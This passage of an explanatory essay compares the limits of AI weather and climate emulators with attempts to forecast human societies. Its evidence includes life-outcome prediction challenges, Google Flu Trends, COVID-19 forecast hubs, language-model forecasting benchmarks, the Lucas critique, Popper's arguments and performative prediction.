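The fully learned emulators were accurate when they interpolated between simulated climates, but covering the range of each input separately in training was not enough. ACE2-SOM's training data included the carbon dioxide level and the sea temperature used in the sudden quadrupling, but never together. Only the two hybrids, which kept physical equations for the large-scale flow, worked at least in part under conditions beyond their training data. This is encouraging, but it does not establish a general rule, because there were only two hybrids and one drifted at 4 °C.

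Interpolation also limits what an emulator can add to climate projections. One trained on SHiELD will reproduce SHiELD's projections, including any mistakes about clouds, and its main benefit is that researchers can run it thousands of times. An emulator trained on observations could in principle avoid those mistakes, but it would have to extrapolate. Clark and colleagues leave open whether a fully learned model can simulate the observed climate more accurately than physics-based models and still respond plausibly to a much warmer one.

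## Attempts to forecast human societies

Researchers could check the warming experiments against physics-based models, but forecasters of births, epidemics and elections have no such reference. Nobody has equations for a society that could be solved on a finer grid, and no record captures most of its present state, such as people's plans, health and friendships. Evidence about how well societies can be forecast therefore comes mainly from comparing predictions with what happened.

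A social forecast can go wrong because of chance, missing measurements or a changed relationship. Suppose an outcome y depends on a measured quantity x, an unmeasured quantity z and pure chance e, all independent, with variances of 2, 1 and 1:

y = x + z + e

The variance of y is 4. The best forecast from x alone has an error variance of 2, so it explains half the variation (an R² of 0.5). Measuring z as well would raise R² to 0.75, the most that any data or algorithm could achieve. Suppose that y then starts to respond only half as strongly to x. The old rule now has an error variance of 2.5, equal to the new variance of y, so its R² is zero and it does no better than guessing the average every time. More records from before the change would not help.

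### Individual lives

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues set up the best-known test of life prediction, the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, and described it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used data from a study of 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables per family, covering birth to age nine. For half the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, eviction and a parent's layoff, and they had to predict the same outcomes for the rest.

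Of the 160 teams that made valid entries, the best reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than from guessing the average for every child. A simple regression did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them barely improved accuracy.

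To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, many of them chosen because the best algorithm had badly misjudged the child's grades. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = variance of outcomes among people with identical data + squared error in estimating those people's average

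Better algorithms can reduce only the second part. The interviews gave examples of what contributes to the first part. Charles spent one term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games, and his grade average was 1.75, compared with a predicted 3.15. His grades later recovered. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning, which was not recorded in the survey, and she did better than predicted. Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, but their relationship was violent, and she did far worse than predicted.

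The part of the prediction error that comes from estimating a model with limited data is large because there are so few children. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, there would still be 500,500 terms to estimate from 2,121 children. Later interviews can explain single cases, but they can't show how much of the total error each cause accounts for. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

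Registers covering a whole country solve the problem of small samples. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a challenge in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023, from data up to the end of 2020. One version used tax, work, housing and family records for about 5.9 million people. The other used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for 987 people in the training set and 395 in the test set. The F1 score combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted, and a perfect forecast scores 1.

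| Forecast | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, partner, existing children and education | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| The person's stated plans to have children | 0.64 | Not recorded |
| Best entry | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling set by chance | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The survey had an advantage because 22% of its respondents had a child, compared with 15% of people in the registers. When the team equalised these shares, the survey score fell to 0.63, and its margin of error included the registers' 0.59. But the register model still made larger errors when both models made predictions for the same people. Its score barely improved beyond about 100,000 training cases, so millions more records did not make up for the missing question about plans. A transformer trained on life histories and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, slightly behind an ensemble of decision trees.

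To estimate the ceiling, the team simulated people whose births depended only on age, partner, plans and chance. Chance decided when a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. Even a model given each person's age, partner and plans made errors. The true ceiling is probably lower than the simulated one, because nobody in the simulation changed their mind and no one without a partner had a child. Still, the best entries fall well short of the simulated ceiling, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains only part of their error.

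Both challenges leave out one source of error, which is change over time in the relationship between the data and the outcome. Participants trained on outcomes from the same years as the test, but for different people. Someone forecasting births at the end of 2020 would have had to learn from earlier years, before the pandemic. Salganik and colleagues acknowledge that a true forecast would have been harder.

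Results for other outcomes vary widely. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) used the Danish model life2vec to predict deaths within four years from national registers. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (Breen and Seltzer, 2026) gives the model's correlation score as 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences in age make such predictions much easier, so Breen and Seltzer studied 121,000 American men all born in 1910. They predicted each man's age at death from his census record at about 30, and the best R² was 0.013.

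*LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that correctly predicts both a person's next major life event and their age when it happens 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model. Its accuracy drops between the ages of 20 and 30, when many such events happen. Education and social position seem more predictable. Breen and Seltzer cite a study that predicted midlife socioeconomic status from 4,000 variables with an R² of about 0.5. In *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), childhood essays, teachers' ratings and genetic data together explained about 38% of the variation in education at age 33 among people born in Britain in 1958.

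### From persons to populations

Men with college degrees in Breen and Seltzer's data lived on average nearly three years longer than those with only elementary schooling. That gap is compatible with an R² near zero. Suppose two groups of equal size live to 77 and 80 on average, and ages at death within each have a standard deviation of 8 years. The difference between the groups then accounts for 2.25 of a total variance of 66.25, or 3.4%.

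Yet the average for a group is easy to predict. For a pension fund with 10,000 members from one of these groups, chance moves the average age at death by only about 8/√10,000, or 0.08 years. Averaging reduces errors that are independent from person to person, but not errors from a new treatment or an epidemic that shifts everyone's chances together.

Demographic forecasts benefit from this averaging and from the slow turnover of populations. Nearly everyone who will be 40 in twenty years is already alive and counted, so migration and deaths are the main unknowns. Births are harder to forecast, and Sivak and colleagues note that future fertility in countries with low birth rates is uncertain.

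Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the horizon is very short or when an outcome's future value is closely related to its past value. Electricity demand meets both conditions. Grid operators usually forecast the next day's demand to within a few per cent, because demand follows daily and weekly cycles and varies with temperature, which weather services forecast well.

### Epidemics

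Google Flu Trends used the terms people typed into Google to estimate how many Americans were currently visiting a doctor with flu-like illness, because official figures arrived about two weeks late. Its developers had tested 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 data points, so some matches were bound to be coincidences. They removed terms about high school basketball, which has the same season as flu. The first version failed to detect the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual season.

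The revised version of Google Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point it gave more than double the official figure. Its average error was 56% larger than that of a seasonally adjusted projection from old official data. A model that combined the Google searches with the official data had an error 25% smaller than the projection's, so the searches did contain some information.

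A likely cause of Google Flu Trends' error is that the relationship between flu searches and flu changed. Google began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. ECMWF's emulator had similar trouble when its starting analysis changed, but Google Flu Trends kept running for years with a visible error. The developers could have corrected much of it, since one week's error predicted the next week's.

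During the COVID-19 pandemic, an American project called the Forecast Hub collected competing forecasts each week before the outcomes were known. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on weekly deaths in 55 places over 79 weeks. A combination of the eligible models was more accurate overall than any of its members. It took the median of the models' forecasts at each probability level, so one extreme forecast hardly affected it (*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*).

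The useful horizon depended on what the teams were forecasting. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the combined forecast covered deaths up to four weeks ahead. In September 2021 the hub cut its forecasts of cases from four weeks to one, and of hospital admissions from 28 days to 14, because the longer ones had proved unreliable. Deaths come weeks after infections, so this month's case counts already contain much of the information about next month's deaths. Next month's cases depend on infections that have not happened yet, on new variants, and on how people react to the outbreak, policy and the forecasts themselves.

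Only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. The scores cover 556,050 predictions, but these come from a single pandemic with a handful of national waves, and counts in neighbouring states often rose and fell together. The predictions therefore provide much less evidence about turning points than their number suggests. The hub's baseline repeated the latest figure, with a spread taken from past changes. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used a similar baseline and concluded that forecasts three and four weeks ahead were of limited use.

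### Recessions and structural breaks

Economic forecasters, too, have rarely predicted recessions before they began. Their average scores can still be good, because an economy usually grows at about the same rate as the year before, so forecasts of little change do well. Suppose growth stays within half a percentage point of 2% in nine years out of ten and is −2% in the tenth. Someone who always forecasts 2% has an average error of at most 0.85 points but misses the recession, the year that matters most. The weather networks trained without strong cyclones had ordinary global scores for the same reason.

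The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, and their causes differed. Governments also changed the rules between recessions, for example by giving up fixed exchange rates in the early 1970s. Economists call such a lasting change a structural break.

Markets can also overreact to a shock. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply towards no further interest rate rises by the Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the firm's superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment sells these forecasts and picked the example, so the case is weak evidence of how often people beat markets.

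### Language models as forecasters

Language models can attempt almost any question about the future, but they are difficult to test fairly. The training data of a model trained in 2026 may already include the result of a 2025 election. Testers can restrict the model to questions settled after its training data end, and to web pages from before the outcome, but answers can still leak, for instance if an old page has since been updated. *AI forecasting in 2026* therefore casts doubt on claims, based on already settled questions, that language models beat top forecasters. The benchmark ForecastBench avoids the problem, as Epoch AI explains, by including only questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known.

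ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions automatically from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. It also takes "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and these more often concern one-off events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but called the benchmark relatively easy.

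*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard as of 20 April 2026. Higher scores are better, and the number of questions is in brackets.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 63.9 (521) | 80.3 (56) | 70.9 |
| Cassi, a specialised AI system | 61.5 (1,421) | 75.8 (200) | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, shown the crowd's forecast | 61.5 (2,163) | 75.6 (281) | 67.8 |

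AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July. By July, a newer version of Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The overall difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledges that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that comparing them with newer systems requires a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time.

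Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update in teams. It also points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, are really about data series. Finally, it argues that models may copy the market prices they receive. An earlier analysis by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices.

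A system that repeats the market price will score as well as the market without forecasting anything. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the price in August. Of the forecasters with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The copying objection therefore doesn't favour the humans, who also failed to beat the market reliably, but it does make a high score on market questions weak evidence of independent judgement.

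The same issue came up in a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve decisions, which Good Judgment describes. An AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment's forecasters did better in September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. One such success is weak evidence, since an event with a true probability of 92% happens most of the time. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions.

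Metaculus compares bots with up-to-date human forecasts. A team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, most of them short-term. The table gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie. The scores are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
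|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Human professionals still held the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots did better in a separate Metaculus contest, where they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August. De Neufville works with a company that builds one of the competing systems, but the leaderboard is public.

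The best AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. The remaining challenges he lists include conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are hard to score because only one party wins, and nobody learns what the market would have done under the other.

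## Which findings carry over from physical systems to societies

In *Pre-read for Wednesday, February 21* (2024), the sociologist Matthew Salganik, who had helped run the Fragile Families Challenge, asked his students whether other fields could repeat what GraphCast had done for weather. He asked about sociology and about the International Monetary Fund's projections, which he likened to a one-year weather forecast for the world economy.

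The atmosphere is chaotic and too complicated to solve exactly, yet neural networks learned to forecast it from its past states. Societies are also complicated and leave records, so a large network trained on enough of those records might learn to model a society. *Save 2050* (2026) treats meteorology as the first field to confirm that every domain will have its own foundation model, and points to simulated societies built from language models as a sign of what comes next. An earlier version of the idea, in *From Social Data Mining to Forecasting Socio-Economic Crisis* (2010), held that weather forecasting proved people can predict complex systems, provided they have a mathematical description and enough data. Emulators have since forecast the weather without being given that description, but their training data came from models that had one.

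None of the emulator experiments involved people, so applying their results to societies is an inference. How far the results apply depends on whether societies share the features that made the atmosphere learnable.

| Condition | Atmosphere | Society | Nearest emulator result when the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Physical laws stay the same | Laws, institutions and habits change | Networks trained at one Reynolds number had errors of 35% or more at ten times that number |
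| Stationary statistics | Slow warming | Growth, with occasional sudden breaks | ACE2 cooled some land when the seas warmed by 2 °C |
| A nearly complete record of the state | Wind, temperature and moisture everywhere, at large scales | Few records of plans and beliefs | Good forecasts, but wrong responses to a push |
| Many independent examples | Decades of storms in every ocean | About a dozen American recessions since 1945 | Networks that had no strong cyclones in training forecast Category 5 storms as too weak |
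| A trusted model to fill gaps | Physics-based models | None of similar reliability | Simulated warmer climates repaired ACE's response |
| Indifference to forecasts | Storms ignore them | People react to them | No experiment |

The atmosphere meets these conditions only in part. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that the historical record contains a single slow response to outside influences, and that those influences changed together. Emulators trained on that record forecast next week's weather well but often mispredicted a warmer climate. Which result applies to societies therefore depends on the question. Forecasting next month's unemployment under unchanged policy is like forecasting the weather, while forecasting the effect of a new kind of tax is like predicting a warmer climate.

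A forecast only needs the relationship it relies on to last as long as the forecast does. Grid operators, for example, forecast tomorrow's electricity demand well although no two days are alike. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) rejects the analogy between physical systems and societies altogether. It argues, too strongly, that because social processes follow no fixed laws, a projection from social data is a true prediction only if the future is exactly like the past. Its example is predictive policing software, which estimates where crimes will happen and in some cases was right less than 1% of the time.

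### When policy changes the rules

The economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known argument that such relationships fail when governments try to use them. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote the economic models of his day in a form that would also fit a weather emulator:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is outside influences such as tax rates, e is random shocks, and θ is fixed numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists changed x and ran the model forward, much as climate researchers raise the sea temperature in an emulator. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. A new policy changes expectations and therefore θ.

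One of his cases is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose output rises half a per cent above its trend for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. For years inflation averages 2%, and people expect 2%, so output is 1% above trend whenever inflation reaches 4%. The government then holds inflation at 4% permanently. People come to expect 4%, and the extra output disappears. A network trained on the earlier years, with inflation as an input, would still predict output 1% above trend.

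Lucas also estimated how large such errors can be, using a tax credit for firms that buy machines. If a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and interest is 14%, a firm that buys it and sells it a year later pays a net 114 − 85 = 29, ignoring other taxes.

- A permanent 10% credit cuts the price to 90 but also cuts the value of the used machine to 76.5. The year costs 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1, a saving of 2.9.
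- A credit for this year only leaves the used machine worth 85. The year costs 102.6 − 85 = 17.6, a saving of 11.4.

A temporary credit gives firms about four times as much reason to buy now as a permanent one. Lucas calculated that a credit that is on for one year and off for five, on average, would affect investment about 4.5 times as much as predicted by a model that treats the credit as permanent. He expected the ratio to be somewhat lower because firms take time to invest.

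ACE2 had a related problem when it attributed land warming to carbon dioxide, because sea temperature and carbon dioxide had always risen together. In Lucas's example, the credit firms get today and the credit they expect tomorrow have always moved together, and only today's credit is in the data. The physical case is easier to repair because researchers separated the two causes with new simulations, and the answer will not change. Firms' expectations can change again because they depend on what firms have learned about the government.

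Lucas granted that the models made good short-term forecasts but argued that this accuracy is no evidence that their policy simulations are reliable. The warming experiments with ACE2 and cBottle support this argument in climate modeling. Beucler and colleagues likewise conclude that a lower short-range error does not guarantee a more accurate response to outside changes.

Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. *The Lucas critique in practice*, a Federal Reserve working paper, surveyed the articles that cite Lucas and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Tests on British demand for money and other economic relationships found evidence against it. This is good evidence that some relationships survive some changes of policy, but it doesn't show which ones will survive the next change.

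Lucas's remedy was to treat θ as a function of the policy rule and estimate that function from past data. This resembles training a network on many Lorenz systems with different heating instead of one. The method needs records from several kinds of policy. It also needs a public that understands the rule, because people's responses to a policy they don't understand are hard to predict. Lucas concluded that to forecast how citizens will respond, governments must share their plans with them.

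### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that long-term prophecy about societies is impossible in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that science typically makes conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will follow". He thought unconditional long-range predictions, such as the dates of eclipses, work only for systems that, like the solar system but unlike modern society, are isolated, stationary and recurrent.

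Climate scientists already follow this advice where their work depends on people. They project the temperature in 2100 that would follow from a given path of emissions, without predicting which path people will take.

Popper also argued that discoveries strongly influence history and that nobody can scientifically predict their own future discoveries, so nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on them. A demographer in 1950 with perfect records of every birth could not have allowed for the contraceptive pill, which came into use in the 1960s. Emulators can sometimes forecast a storm that is new to a region because their training data include similar storms from elsewhere, but in 1950 no country had data on the pill's effects.

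Popper limited the conclusion himself. In a preface quoted by *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he allows that researchers can test social theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the philosopher Richard Hudelson's objection that Popper never showed that laws of social development cannot exist. Popper's argument from knowledge is harder to answer, but it applies mainly to long-range predictions, since few inventions change a country's birth rate within a year.

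### Forecasts that change the outcome

A hurricane does not respond to its forecast, but the people in its path do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives its name to the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. Loans are a common example. Narayanan and Salganik (2020), in *Limits to prediction*, point out that a bank may charge more interest to borrowers it expects to default, which makes default more likely. Suppose the default rate, in per cent, is

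outcome = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

A bank that at first forecasts no defaults finds that 10% of its borrowers default. After retraining on that result, it forecasts 10% and raises its interest rates, and 15% default. When it forecasts 15%, 17.5% default. The forecast and the default rate both settle at 20%. The bank's model is then exactly right, but half of those defaults would not have happened if the bank had kept its first forecast.

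People can also react against a forecast. Let the outcome be the extra delay on a road, in minutes compared with a normal day:

outcome = 10 − 1.5 × forecast

A forecast of 10 keeps so many drivers away that the delay is −5, meaning the road is faster than usual. Retraining on that result gives a forecast of −5, which attracts drivers and makes the delay 17.5. Retraining again gives a forecast of 17.5 and a delay of −16.25. A forecast of 4 would have been correct from the start, since 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4, but each retrained forecast is 1.5 times as far from 4 as the one before.

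In these examples, retraining converges when the reaction is weaker than the forecast (a factor between −1 and 1) and fails when it is stronger. *Performative Prediction* proves more generally that retraining converges at a steady rate if the data shift only slightly when the model changes and the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

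Even if repeated retraining settles on a forecast, that forecast may not be the best one. Suppose an outcome averages 10 whatever the forecast, but its variance is four times the forecast. Retraining on squared error leads to a forecast of 10, with an expected squared error of 40. A forecast of 8 would have an expected squared error of only 36, the sum of a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 32. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the gap between the settled forecast and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

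A forecaster who models how people react to forecasts can do better than one who only retrains. In the road example, two rounds of forecasts and delays are enough to work out the line and find the 4, if chance plays no part. *From Social Data Mining to Forecasting Socio-Economic Crisis* mentions laboratory experiments which suggest that forecasts can account for people's responses. Outside the laboratory, the reaction itself may change, for instance if drivers stop trusting the forecast. In some systems, people also have a reason to make the forecast fail. Narayanan and Salganik give two examples. In the stock market, traders act on any information about future prices, so it stops being useful for prediction. In armed conflict, a side that can see a war coming may take steps to avoid it.

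### What the emulator results support

Evidence from emulators weakens the common objection that societies cannot be forecast because they are chaotic. Networks have learned both the short-term course of chaotic systems and, with suitable training, their long-run statistics. If a society kept the same rules for centuries, chaos alone would not prevent a network from learning how often recessions occur.

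A shortage of data may also be less serious than it looks. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but emulators needed about 40. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search for a past state almost identical to the present one. Networks instead learn a smooth rule, don't have to follow the fast small-scale motions, and can learn from similar storms in other regions. Records from many countries might help similarly, by showing what happened elsewhere under a policy that is new to one country. But the physics of a cyclone is the same in every ocean, whereas Narayanan and Salganik warn that the link between inputs and outcomes may differ between societies. Even within one atmosphere, winter storms could not replace tropical cyclones as training data.

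Averages across a population are steadier than individual lives, and results from emulators suggest that averages can be forecast without much of the detail. The Lorenz-96 networks of Hassanzadeh and colleagues forecast the slow variables better without the fast ones. By analogy, a model of unemployment might not need to follow every worker. But according to the same paper, models with missing variables fail to reproduce responses to outside changes, and in Lucas's economy the missing variable is people's expectations. A model of averages may therefore forecast better than a detailed one under existing policy but fail when policy changes.

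Frequent retraining deals with slow change. Lucas describes forecasters who corrected their equations by the average of recent errors and beat the published versions of the same models. The economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott developed a formal version in which θ drifts at random, and it also forecast well in the short term. Forecasters who refit a relationship every year are off by about 1 unit if it shifts by 1 unit a year, but they are off by 10 in a year when it jumps by 10, which is when an accurate forecast matters most. Lucas thought some policies cause such jumps. For example, when people know a tax surcharge is temporary, they immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

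Language models have an advantage over weather emulators because they learn from written accounts of why things happen. A network trained only on economic statistics can detect a tax reform only after it takes effect, but a language model can read the bill beforehand. This may help explain why, according to *Save 2050*, AI systems now forecast roughly as well as active human forecasters and are closing in on teams of top professionals. But much of the evidence concerns short-term questions, and explanations in books are a weaker guide than equations. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that theories of society have fuzzy limits and that nobody has compared them with data as systematically as physical theories.

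Simulated societies could in principle supply training data for unfamiliar conditions, as SHiELD did for ACE, but they have the same weakness. Beucler and colleagues point out that testing a network against a simulation shows only that it matches the simulation. Climate models at least use equations that physicists have checked in other settings, while simulated people built from a language model would reflect what the model learned from text, including its mistakes about how people behave.

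### Where a society is easier to predict than the weather

People have habits, sign contracts and keep to timetables. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) cites a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were in their most-visited location 70% of the time. For most people, guessing the usual place should work nearly as well next month as tomorrow. Unlike the atmosphere, people can also report their intentions, as they did in the Dutch births survey.

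At the other extreme are hit songs and viral posts. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Hofman et al., 2016) describes two imaginary worlds. In "skill world", a book's success depends almost entirely on some quality that researchers could in principle measure, so better data would make forecasts nearly perfect. In "luck world", even a perfect forecaster could only predict the same average success for every book. The paper compares the first to the return of a comet and the second to the roll of a die. Apart from special cases, nobody knows where a given social outcome lies between the two worlds. Atmospheric scientists can estimate their limit by running a trusted simulation twice from nearly identical states. Social scientists can rerun events only in small experiments, so they often can't tell whether a forecast is poor because of the model or because of a limit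 on what can be predicted.

The choice of score also makes the comparison harder. Hofman and colleagues reanalysed Twitter posts from February 2015, using one simple model to predict how widely each post would spread. Depending on which reasonable score and data a researcher chose, the same model's predictions could be called extremely accurate or could leave 60% of the variation unexplained. For this sort of reason, Narayanan and Salganik consider direct numerical comparisons between domains meaningless. A high score in weather and a low one in sociology therefore do not by themselves show that societies are less predictable.

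Two experiments could test the inference more directly. Researchers could build a simulated economy whose members form expectations, train a network on decades of its data under one policy rule, and then change the rule. This would measure how much the problem described by the Lucas critique worsens a modern network's predictions. They could also train a network on real records from many countries, leaving out every country that went through a particular kind of reform, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones, and then test it on those countries. This would show whether anything like translocation works between societies.
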